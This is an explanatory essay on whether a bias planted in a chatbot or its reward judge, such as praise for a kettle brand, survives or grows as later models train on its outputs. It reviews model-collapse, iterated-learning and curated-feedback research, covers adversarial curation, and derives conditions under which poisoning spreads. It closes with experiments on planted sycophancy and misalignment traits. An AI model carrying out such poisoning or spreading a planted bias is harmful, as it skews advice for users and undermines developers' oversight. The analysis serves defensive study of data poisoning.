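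A link between praise and winning is more likely to come from differences between models. Suppose the biased model is better than another model in the pool and wins 70% of their kettle comparisons, and the praise itself makes no difference. The biased model praises Brenmoor in 13% of its kettle answers, and the other model does so in 2%. When only one answer in a pair contains praise, that answer usually comes from the better model, so the answer with praise would win about 65% of the time. A judge that picked the better answers would therefore have produced a skew as large as the one for lists in the Skywork data. A judge that favoured the biased model's style could produce the same skew even if that model's answers were no better.

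But very few pairs would praise the brand in just one answer. If one prompt in 10,000 is about kettles, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain ten kettle comparisons, and only one or two of them would have such one-sided praise. A dataset of 850,000 pairs would contain about a dozen with one-sided praise. A reward model seems unlikely to learn a brand preference from so few examples, especially when better writing explains the results equally well.

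On the web route, the link would have to form during pretraining. In the earlier example, AI wrote 33% of the kettle advice in a crawl, and the biased model wrote 30% of that. About 5.3% of the AI-written advice would praise Brenmoor, compared with 2% of the human-written advice. If the next base model learned both kinds of writing and a judge preferred the chatbot kind for its clarity, the judge's choices could raise the rate of praise from 3.1% towards 5.3%. They would probably not raise it further, because other chatbots write equally clear advice that recommends other kettles. Fine-tuning on example conversations might already have caused the same shift before the judge scored anything.

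A bias in style would spread much more easily, because it can appear in answers to any prompt. With the same rates of 13% and 2% and a 70% win rate for the better model, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 9,400 in which only the winning answer showed the bias and 5,000 in which only the losing answer did. The difference is 4.4% of the dataset. This is close to the 5% at which Hahm and colleagues saw the keyword spread, although the pairs they added were not offset by any with the keyword only in the losing answer.

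## What model collapse predicts for a planted bias

Even when no judge or preference dataset selects among answers, a bias can become more or less common as each new model imitates text by earlier models. Researchers have studied this mostly under the name model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which models lose rare content, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

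### Rare text disappears first

The main cause is finite sampling. Suppose one text in 10,000 has some feature, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 10,000 new texts. The chance that none of them has the feature is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

Suppose a rare feature is expected to appear in just one of the texts a model generates. If it appears in none, a model trained only on those texts has no example to learn from, and neither does any later model in the chain. If it happens to appear in two, its rate has doubled by chance, and the next model learns from the higher rate.

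Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If $\lambda$ texts have a rare feature at the start, the chance that it has vanished after $k$ generations is approximately $e^{-\lambda g_k}$, where $g_1 = 1$ and $g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$. This gives the following chances:

| Texts with the feature at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
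|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |

A feature with ten times as many copies lasts roughly ten times as long.

The expected share of the feature never changes, because the chains in which it spreads offset those in which it disappears. In any single chain, however, a feature with original share $p_0$ eventually appears in either all of the texts, with probability $p_0$, or none of them, with probability $1 - p_0$.

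Suppose a model praises Brenmoor in 13% of its kettle answers, and each successor learns about kettles only from 10,000 answers by the model before it. If many such chains of models ran long enough, 13% of them would end up praising Brenmoor in every kettle answer and the rest would never praise it. A standard approximation from population genetics gives an average of about 7,700 generations for a chain to reach either outcome. After ten generations, the rate would typically have moved by only about one percentage point, up or down.

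Sampling therefore tends to erase a rare planted bias, and it could eventually make a common one universal. It does not favour the attacker's content, so an unplanted habit that appears equally often is just as likely to disappear or become universal.

Real models also make errors that pure resampling does not. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. Performance fell, but the drop was small when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. In one example, the ninth generation continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Resampling can lose existing content but can't add new content like this, which arises when a model can't represent or learn its training data exactly.

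### Keeping the old text

In the simplest collapse experiments, each generation's text replaces all earlier training text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that real training sets grow. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which presumably included much of the same older material.

They compared the two approaches by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When the latest model's stories replaced the earlier ones, the error on real test stories rose with each generation. When they kept all the stories, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training sets didn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when trained on equally large sets of only the latest model's stories.

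The same researchers derived the effect exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's expected error is $E_1$, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_n = n E_1 \ \text{ (replacing)}, \qquad E_n = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} E_1 \ \text{ (accumulating)}.$$

If data accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it is added, so its noise contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the original if each batch replaces the previous one, but only 1.55 times if the batches accumulate.

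This result concerns random noise, which differs in each generation and partly cancels out. A planted bias always pushes in the same direction. Suppose half of an archive is human kettle advice, 2% of which praises Brenmoor, and the other half is advice from the biased model, 13% of which does. A model that copies the archive faithfully praises Brenmoor 7.5% of the time. Adding its answers to the archive leaves the overall rate at 7.5%, and the same is true for every later model, so accumulation dilutes the bias only when the human and biased advice are first combined.

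New human text dilutes the bias further, but slowly. Suppose each round adds $m$ human texts with the normal rate of praise and $k$ texts from the newest model, bringing the archive to $n_t$ texts. The excess over the human rate is then multiplied by $1 - m/n_t$, which gets closer to 1 as the archive grows. If each round's texts replace the old ones instead, the excess is multiplied by the recirculated share $s$ each time.

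In the earlier crawl example, the biased model wrote 10% of the kettle advice and raised the rate of praise from 2% to 3.1%, an excess of 1.1 points. Suppose every later batch is the same size, with 90% from people and 10% from the newest model, and no judge adds any new bias:

| Later rounds | Excess if new text replaces old | Excess if old text stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
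| 1 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.13 |

The web probably falls between the two columns, since some pages disappear and developers don't weight all years equally. But a new crawl still collects many old pages, so replacement alone is a poor model of the web.

Keeping old text also prevents a rare bias from disappearing by chance, because the contaminated pages remain in the archive even if a later model writes no new ones. This matters most for questions about Brenmoor itself, which few other pages mention.

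### A dispute about the word "collapse"

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, and the disappearance of rare content. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

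Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

Researchers also disagree about whether small amounts of synthetic data cause collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding the latest model's output to the original data avoids collapse if the proportion of output is small. It also cites a finding that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, summarize a 2025 paper by Dohmatob and colleagues as showing strong collapse from small synthetic fractions. These results need not conflict, because a model can be permanently worse than one trained on real data without getting worse in every generation.

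The kettle bias would not count as collapse under any of these definitions, because a rise in praise for one brand from 2% to 3.1% of kettle advice would barely affect a model's average error on general text. A training process can therefore pass on the bias without collapsing in any sense that researchers use.

Some remedies for collapse would also help preserve a planted bias. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies the new randomness in each training round as the main cause of collapse, and finds that larger synthetic samples slow the process. Larger samples are also less likely to miss a rare bias. In simulations with only ten samples per generation, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that training on several recent models' output delays total collapse but doesn't prevent it. When each generation trained on output from all past models, only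 one of 100 runs collapsed completely within 500 generations. The other 99 kept some variety, which could include a planted bias.

More recent work suggests that counting mentions of a rare item may miss changes in its content. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on a mixture of new real pictures and the previous model's output, which they sometimes altered slightly. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. Brenmoor's name might remain common while the warm recommendations turn into neutral mentions, especially if people edit the text between generations. This is only an analogy, because the models were small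 and produced images.

### What the learner adds

The models described so far have no preferences of their own and only copy. Cognitive scientists had already studied learners that do have preferences, in work on how languages pass from one generation to the next. In iterated learning, one learner studies examples, guesses the rule behind them, and produces new examples for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed this process for learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with the same prior $p(h)$, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before the learner sees any examples. After seeing examples $d$, the learner draws a hypothesis from

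$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\, p(h)$$

and uses it to produce the next examples.

The first examples gradually lose their influence, and the learners' hypotheses come to follow the prior, $p(h)$. The prior is a stable endpoint because if one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from $p(h)$, the next learner's is too. The first learner generates data with probability $p(d \mid h)$, and the next draws its hypothesis from the posterior $p(h \mid d)$. By Bayes' rule, that hypothesis is again a random draw from $p(h)$. This process is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, which here alternates between drawing data and drawing hypotheses.

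The result requires the learners to share a prior, draw hypotheses in proportion to their probability, and learn only from the previous learner. If they always choose the most probable hypothesis instead, the chain can exaggerate the prior. If they learn from several teachers (a model trained on the web has an enormous number) or directly from the world, those sources also affect where the chain ends.

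Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4 without changing its weights. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a man's lifespan from his current age. The researchers then picked a random age below that prediction and asked again. They estimated that these chains of predictions reached a stable distribution after two rounds, although the starting ages came from a range extending to 150 years.

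Their coin-flip results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 estimated a coin's chance of heads from ten flips, and its estimate set the chance of heads for the next ten. After 12 rounds, most chains were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's prior, and people show a similar pattern. But with only ten flips per round, resampling alone would have pushed many chains to those extremes.

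Guo and colleagues tested chains that do involve training. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original base model on up to 50,000 passages from the previous generation. With LLaMA-2, variety among the rarest sentence constructions fell to 32% of its original level, compared with 88% for the most common.

The starting data also mattered less over time. The researchers began some chains with natural text and others with artificially regular text, then scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The scores started at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33. This fits the idea that the base model's own tendencies take over, but the score is only one measure. The sampling settings also made unlikely words less likely in each generation, which probably contributed to the loss of rare constructions. The researchers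 describe the link with Bayesian learning as a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence.

According to Guo and colleagues, Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in a model's prior if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayes' rule. This process could amplify a planted bias only if the bias were part of the prior.

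### Is the bias in the data or the prior?

A prior can be treated as a number of imaginary texts that each learner remembers in addition to the real ones. Suppose the prior is worth $c$ texts with praise at rate $\mu$, and the learner sees $n$ real texts with praise at rate $p$. The next model's expected rate is

$$\frac{c\mu + np}{c + n}.$$

The gap between the current rate and $\mu$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $n/(n+c)$ per generation. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 1,000, about 39% of the gap remains after ten generations:

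| Where the bias starts | First dataset | Expected rate after 10 generations | Eventual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the data ($\mu = 2\%$) | 13% | 6.2% | 2% |
| Only in the prior ($\mu = 13\%$) | 2% | 8.8% | 13% |

Brenmoor disappears from the chain in the first case, but in the second the chain develops a bias towards it, despite starting from a clean dataset. These numbers are for a closed chain, with no new human text.

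The prior has less influence as datasets grow. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) showed that a slight, steady increase in the amount of training lets a chain of learners keep what it was taught. In the example above, if each dataset were twice as large as the last, about 82% of the original excess would survive however long the chain ran. A bias in the data could then persist for a long time even though every learner's prior opposed it.

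A bias that returns through the web normally comes from the training data, because a new base model starts from random weights. The model's design and training method may favour common or simple patterns, but they contain no information about kettle brands.

If a company continues training the released model's weights, the preference is already present when training starts. It then acts like a prior, although one that changes whenever the weights do. The experiments by Guo and colleagues are closer to a fixed prior, because every generation began with the same base model. If that base model had already favoured Brenmoor, every generation would have started with that preference, even if the training text had been replaced. Guo and colleagues didn't plant a preference to test this.

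If developers keep reusing the original poisoned judge, it acts like a prior but can push the rate of praise further. With a prior, the chain returns to a fixed rate, while the judge multiplies the odds of praise by $G$ each time it is used. If developers build a new judge from recent models and preference data, the bias it inherits can fade along with the data.

### Why faithful copying limits growth

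A model that imitates its training text may still make a bias slightly stronger in each generation. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how far such errors can build up. In their setup, each round adds $m$ human examples and $k$ examples from the newest model to a growing dataset. If a newly trained model's average bias never differs from that of its training data by more than $\delta$, its distance from the original human level can never exceed

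$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

A simplified argument gives the same limit. Suppose the bias has settled at a distance $B$ from the human level. In the long run, models write a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the data, so the data are off by $Bk/(m+k)$. The next model adds at most $\delta$, so $B \le Bk/(m+k) + \delta$, which rearranges to $B \le \delta(m+k)/m$. The limit is 1.11 times $\delta$ when models write 10% of the text, and five times $\delta$ when they write 80%.

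Faithful sampling keeps $\delta$ small. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a model that can't tell nurses from doctors in pictures of female healthcare workers, two thirds of whom are nurses. If the model samples from what it has learned, it labels about two thirds of new pictures as nurses. If it always gives the most likely answer, it labels all of them as nurses, and the next dataset contains even more nurses.

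Their experiments mostly show the same contrast. They repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on data in which 80% of the new examples came from the model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a method close to ordinary sampling. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the limit they had estimated. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so their language results may overstate the deterioration that ordinary sampling would cause.

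In an image-labelling task, the first model exaggerated gender patterns so much that the limit was useless. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the dataset were women, it predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% or 97%, depending on how many new labels came from the model. For activities that started with more men than women, the predictions became more male.

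Developers often lower a chatbot's temperature, a sampling setting, to make likely words even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. Suppose three kettle brands have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, a single word decides which one the model recommends, and each model learns only from the previous model's answers. The leader's share would rise to 46%, 58%, 73% and then 89% over four generations, even with no judge involved. This helps Brenmoor only if it is already the most common recommendation. If other brands are ahead of it, the same process eventually makes it rarer.

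A biased judge removes most of the protection that faithful sampling offers. For the limit to hold, $\delta$ must be at least as large as the largest change that training can cause at any starting rate. With an odds factor of $e^2$, as in the earlier example, a judge can raise praise from 27% to 73%, so $\delta$ is 46 points. Even with 10% model-written text, the formula then allows a bias of up to 51 points above the human level.

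## When selection makes the bias grow

Selecting which of a model's outputs become training data can make a bias grow. If the selection keeps favoring the same preference, each generation can start from a more skewed mixture than the last. Faithful copying without selection doesn't make the bias grow.

### Retraining on the outputs people choose

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where this leads in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges a favourite, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. A developer who trains on JourneyDB therefore trains on people's choices, even though the dataset omits the pictures users didn't choose and gives no scores.

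In their mathematical version, a model $p_t$ produces $K$ candidates, and a selector picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}},$$

which extends the usual preference formula from two answers to many. The next model learns the distribution of the winners perfectly. If $K$ is very large, the result is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_t}\left[e^{r(z)}\right]}.$$

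This is the same reweighting as in ideal preference training with $\beta = 1$, and here too the effect multiplies with each round. Suppose people's taste gives praise for Brenmoor a bonus of half a point. Five rounds would multiply the odds of praise by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and raise its probability from 2% to 20%, even though no one fits a reward model.

Selection among $K$ candidates can make an output at most $K$ times as common in one round, so selection is weaker with fewer candidates. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, so selection stops changing the model only when all outputs score the same. In the long run, the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that it could produce at the start, in their original proportions to one another.

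Adding human data in every round changes the outcome. Let a share $s$ of the training data consist of chosen outputs and the rest come from a fixed reference set, such as human-made data. The expected reward still ends up above its level in the reference set. But if $s$ is below $1/K$, the proof implies that no output can ever become more than

$$\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

times as common as it is in the reference set. With four candidates and $s = 10\%$, the limit is 1.5 times. With four candidates and $s$ at 25% or more, this proof gives no limit at all.

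Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, including planes, cats and trucks. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated selector kept 2,500. When the selector favoured pictures that an image classifier recognized as planes, the model's output collapsed to planes within ten rounds.

In a second test, the selector favoured no particular class but preferred pictures that the classifier could identify confidently. The shares of the ten classes still became steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the shares stayed roughly equal, although the average reward still rose before levelling off.

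### When some of the selectors are malicious

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* adds an attacker to this process. In its scenario, a company pays people to use a rival's image generator and choose pictures that ordinary users would dislike. Honest users choose according to a reward $r$, and a fraction $\phi_t$ of selectors choose according to a different reward $\tilde r_t$. For a large number of candidates, the update rule becomes

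$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi_t)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi_t\frac{e^{\tilde r_t(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r_t}]}\right].$$

To see who wins, multiply both sides by $e^{r(x)}$ and add up over all outputs. The average of $e^r$, which measures how well the model serves honest users, then changes in one round by

$$(1-\phi_t)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi_t\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r_t}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r_t}]}.$$

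The first term is never negative. The second depends on the covariance, which is positive if the attackers tend to favour the same outputs as honest users and negative if they tend to favour the opposite. As long as the covariance isn't negative, honest preferences keep gaining, and the paper concludes that the model still converges to what users like best. If the covariance is negative, this convergence is no longer guaranteed. Honest users may still win if the first term is larger, but their average reward can also fall or fluctuate.

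This condition gives little protection against a planted brand preference. Most people have no opinion about Brenmoor, so their reward is the same with or without praise for it, and the covariance is zero. By the paper's measure, the attack does no harm, because users are as satisfied as before. But suppose 20% of selectors always choose praise for Brenmoor when they see it and the rest ignore brands. The second group doesn't lower the share of praise on average, so if 2% of answers contain it, one round of selection raises the share to 2.4% when each selector sees two candidates and to 11% when each sees 32.

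The paper's CIFAR-10 test used an attack that honest users would notice. It ranked the classes, with planes as the favourite and trucks last. In every round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 25,000 chosen with the help of a reward model. The attackers could reverse the recorded preference in 20% of the picture pairs used to train that reward model. They selected those pairs to make the covariance as negative as possible, while a penalty kept the poisoned reward model close to the honest one to make it harder to detect.

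Without an attack, the model produced more and more planes, but with the targeted attack it mostly produced unpopular classes such as horses and ships. Reversing a random 20% of the preferences did much less damage, though the results varied widely between runs. In one run the average reward kept rising in the later rounds, and in another it gradually fell. The damage therefore depended on which preferences were corrupted as well as how many.

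The researchers then mixed real pictures into the training data in several proportions. This pulled the model's output towards the real distribution of classes, but not towards the one that users preferred, so the researchers concluded that a limited amount of real data is not a sufficient defence. The result is more encouraging for rivals of the kettle company Brenmoor. They would be content if the next model recommended Brenmoor as often as human writers do, even if its distribution of brands wasn't ideal.

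Both studies use image models, and the class that takes over is one of only ten, which makes it a much larger target than one brand in a web crawl. The attackers also poison the reward model again in every round, using new images from the latest model to work out which preferences to reverse. The test therefore doesn't show that damage from a single attack would grow after the attackers left.

### A small model of the loop

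A single equation can illustrate how selection and dilution compete in the Brenmoor case. Its numbers are assumed, and nobody has fitted it to real training data.

Let $q$ be the share of kettle advice in the training text that praises Brenmoor, and $h$ the share in human-written advice. A base model that copies its training text praises the brand at rate $q$. Preference training multiplies the odds by the judge's odds factor $G$, which gives the released model a rate of $Gq/(1-q+Gq)$. Its answers then make up the recirculated share $s$ of the next training text. For simplicity, all other text, including text from other chatbots, praises Brenmoor at rate $h$:

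$$q_{\text{next}} = (1-s)\,h + s\,\frac{Gq}{1-q+Gq}.$$

If $q$ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so one pass through the loop multiplies the returning praise by about $sG$. The praise therefore grows from a small $q$ only if $sG$ is above 1. For example, a judge that multiplies the odds by 5 can overcome dilution only if the biased model writes more than a fifth of the relevant text. This condition resembles the one Ferbach and colleagues found for $K$ candidates, with $G$ in place of $K$.

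After the first generation, the outcome depends on which judge the developer uses next. The developer may keep the biased judge, replace it with a clean one, or build a new one from material that the biased model helped write.

### Case 1: the biased judge stays

Suppose 1% of human kettle advice praises Brenmoor, half the rate in earlier examples, and $G$ is 5. For the web route, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawled pages contain AI text. If one developer's model wrote 30% of that text, $s$ is 0.072 and $sG$ is only 0.36.

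The share of praise in the training text then settles at about 1.4%, and the released model praises Brenmoor in 6.7% of its kettle answers. Without recirculation, the same judge would have led to 4.8%, so the returned text adds about two percentage points, nearly all within the first few generations.

The outcome changes as the biased model's share of the text grows:

| Recirculated share $s$ | Praise in the training text | Praise in the released model's answers |
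|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.072 | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| 0.24 | 8.1% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 38% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 88% | 97% |

The row for 0.24 describes a web where every chatbot has learned from the same biased judge, so all AI text carries the preference. The judge is no stronger than before, but $sG$ is now 1.2. A reward model that many developers download could therefore do much more damage through the web than one company's private judge.

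A share of 0.9 is possible in a response pool if a developer generates almost all the candidate answers with the previous version of its own model. Praise then rises from 1% of the training text to 4%, 17% and 46% over three generations. By contrast, if 22 unrelated models contributed equally to the pool, each would supply less than 5% of the answers. Model-written data are therefore most dangerous when they all come from one family of models or from models that share a judge.

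*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the stable end point with any number of different outputs. With two kinds of output, it gives the same values as the equation here.

### Case 2: a clean judge takes over

A judge with no preference about Brenmoor has $G = 1$, so the released model simply repeats the rate in its training text. The equation reduces to

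$$q_{\text{next}} - h = s\,(q - h),$$

and the excess over the human rate shrinks by the factor $s$ in each generation, as it did for pure copying.

On the web route with $s = 0.072$, the 0.4-point excess from case 1 falls to 0.03 points after one generation with the clean judge. In the pool with $s = 0.9$, praise starts at 88% and is still at 31% after ten generations. The developer has removed the biased judge, but so many old answers keep returning that the bias takes between six and seven generations to halve. Replacing the judge would fix the bias only slowly unless the developer also replaced the pool.

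### Case 3: the next judge learns the bias

In the third case, the original judge is gone, but the new one has learned from the contaminated material, through either its base model or its preference data. Suppose its odds factor rises in proportion to the excess:

$$G = 1 + c\,(q-h).$$

The number $c$ describes how strongly the judge responds. At $c = 100$, one extra percentage point of praise in the data gives the judge an odds factor of 2. If the data match human writing, $G$ is 1 and the judge is neutral.

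For a very small excess $e = q - h$, there are two contributions to the next model's bias. Copying passes on $e$ itself. The judge adds about $c\,e\,h(1-h)$, because raising the odds factor slightly above 1 changes a rate $h$ by $h(1-h)$ times the increase. Dilution then multiplies the total by $s$, so a small excess grows only if

$$s\,\bigl(1 + c\,h(1-h)\bigr) > 1.$$

With $h = 1\%$ and $s = 0.072$, the bias grows only if $c$ is above roughly 1,300. At that slope, an excess of one percentage point would give the judge an odds factor $G$ of about 14. With $s = 0.9$, $c$ needs to be only about 11, and the same excess would raise $G$ to 1.11.

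One reference point for how strongly a real judge might respond is a judge that inherits its base model's whole excess as a bonus, the possibility considered earlier for a reward model built from a contaminated language model. If praise in the base model had doubled from 1% to 2%, such a judge would have an odds factor of about 2. For small excesses, this means $c = 1/(h(1-h))$, or about 101, and the growth condition becomes $2s > 1$. Even with such a judge, the bias would grow only if the biased model wrote more than half of the relevant text.

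With $c = 100$ and a starting share of 2%, the two routes quickly diverge:

| Generation | Praise in the training text, $s = 0.072$ | Praise in the training text, $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.03% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 52% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 88% |

A judge could respond more strongly than this if its preference data were also skewed, or much less strongly if training on other comparisons removed the preference. None of the judge studies described earlier measured $c$ for a planted bias.

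Whether an excess grows also depends on its size. At $s = 0.072$, an odds factor of about 8.6 would be enough to make an excess of a full point grow, less than the 14 implied by the slope for tiny excesses. With $c = 1{,}000$, an excess of 0.3 points would shrink but one of 0.4 points would grow. An attacker might therefore only need to push the excess past such a threshold temporarily, though a judge this sensitive seems unlikely.

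### Why only the third case reinforces itself

In case 1, the returned text preserves part of the bias gained in each generation, but only the planted judge adds more. Without that judge, case 1 becomes case 2, in which the bias shrinks.

In case 3, the returned text also supplies the push, because more praise in the data makes the next judge more biased. That judge makes the next model praise Brenmoor more often, and the model's answers add more praise to the data. If the growth condition holds, the bias can keep increasing after every copy of the original judge has disappeared, which is self-reinforcement in the strict sense. If the condition fails, a new judge may still inherit some bias, but each pass through the loop removes more bias than it adds.

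The closest published analogue is the study by Wei and colleagues, in which people select the outputs and their tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Each person's preferences are a list of weights $w_t$ for different features of an output. After each round, the weights move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in preference training.) In the study's equations, when the model trains only on chosen outputs, any single output can take over permanently if it already dominates and people's tastes already match it.

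In Wei and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, planes rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds when people initially preferred planes, and cats took over when people initially preferred cats. The experiment is closer to case 1 than it sounds, because preferences moved only 1% of the way in each round and favoured the eventual winner from the start. A fixed preference would probably have produced much the same result. They also varied how fast preferences drifted and still saw one class take over.

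With 90% real pictures in every round, the class shares stayed close to equal whichever class people had preferred at first. In other runs with an initial preference for planes, the researchers followed four less favoured classes, each making up 10% of the real data. Their shares ended between 9.7% and 11.3% with 80% real pictures, but fell to between 5.9% and 7.7% with 50%.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. Their proof sets a much stricter condition than the experiments suggest is necessary. At the strength of selection they used, chosen outputs would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data, but the system already looked stable at 10%. The theorem therefore shows that a safe proportion exists but is little help in estimating how high it can be.

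### What the small model leaves out

The equation replaces all the training text in every generation, whereas real developers keep old pages. If each generation replaces only a fixed fraction of the text, the bias grows or decays more slowly, but the end points and the conditions for growth stay the same. The equation also holds $s$ constant, but the AI share of the web has been rising, and a model's share of that AI text depends on how many people use it.

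It also leaves out what people choose to publish. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner filters the training data and the public decides which outputs to share. If the owner and the public have some favourite outputs in common, only those survive in the long run. If they have none in common, the theory predicts that only the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences affect only which of those remain.

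In the small model, the two influences would multiply. If the judge increases the odds of praise fivefold but people are half as likely to publish an answer that contains it, the combined factor is roughly 2.5. Readers who dislike obvious advertising could thus halve $G$ without knowing that a judge was biased, while those who like confident recommendations could raise it.

Falahati and colleagues ran one of the few such tests with text. They repeatedly retrained GPT-2, an early language model, while the owner and the public selected sentences by length. In the run where their preferences conflicted, the public wanted sentences of five or six words and the owner wanted shorter ones. Sentence length first moved towards the owner's range and then settled at around four words. A word count is much easier to select for than a brand preference, and both sides' preferences stayed fixed.

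Human writing may change too. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions. If people buy Brenmoor kettles on a chatbot's advice and then write good reviews, $h$ rises, and the human text that was supposed to dilute the bias begins to reflect it. Bad reviews from disappointed customers would lower $h$.

The equation follows one biased model and treats all the others as neutral, but chatbots also learn from one another. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's selected outputs and partly on real data. In such a system, a developer with an unbiased judge could pick up the preference from a competitor's model, while a developer with a biased judge could pick up competing preferences.

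Finally, the equation assumes that selection and copying work perfectly. If each new model kept only half of the excess in its training text, and the judge inherited all of what remained, the condition for growth would rise from $s > 0.5$ to $s > 1$, which no training set can meet.

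## Experiments that train models on their predecessors' outputs

Models copy one another's habits imperfectly, and researchers can measure how much is passed on. Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in language models, trained chains of successors on their outputs, and evaluated more than 1,000 models. In most chains the trait held steady or faded. Three other teams saw biases grow under different conditions, so it matters which conditions resemble real training on model outputs published on the web.

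### Seven planted traits

The traits were sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious optimism called "lucky", a mystical tone called "bliss", and "misalignment", which came from a dataset of reckless financial advice.

To start a chain, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small set of examples of the trait, in some cases only two dozen. This seed model answered open questions about everyday dilemmas in areas such as work and health. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the ordinary model on those answers, had the copy write the next batch, and repeated the process. In nearly all of these chains, every round started from the ordinary model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

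GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, both for the trait and for the coherence of the writing. A chain counts as amplifying the trait if any one trait score from the fourth round onwards is at least 15 points above the seed model's, so a long chain has more chances to qualify. A slow climb of ten points doesn't count, and a chain whose seed model scores above 85 can't qualify.

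### Most copies stay level or fade

Roe and colleagues first trained models of 4 billion and 70 billion parameters on chat answers. Traits stayed steadier when each round used more text. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss trait stayed at roughly the same level, and in some chains it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

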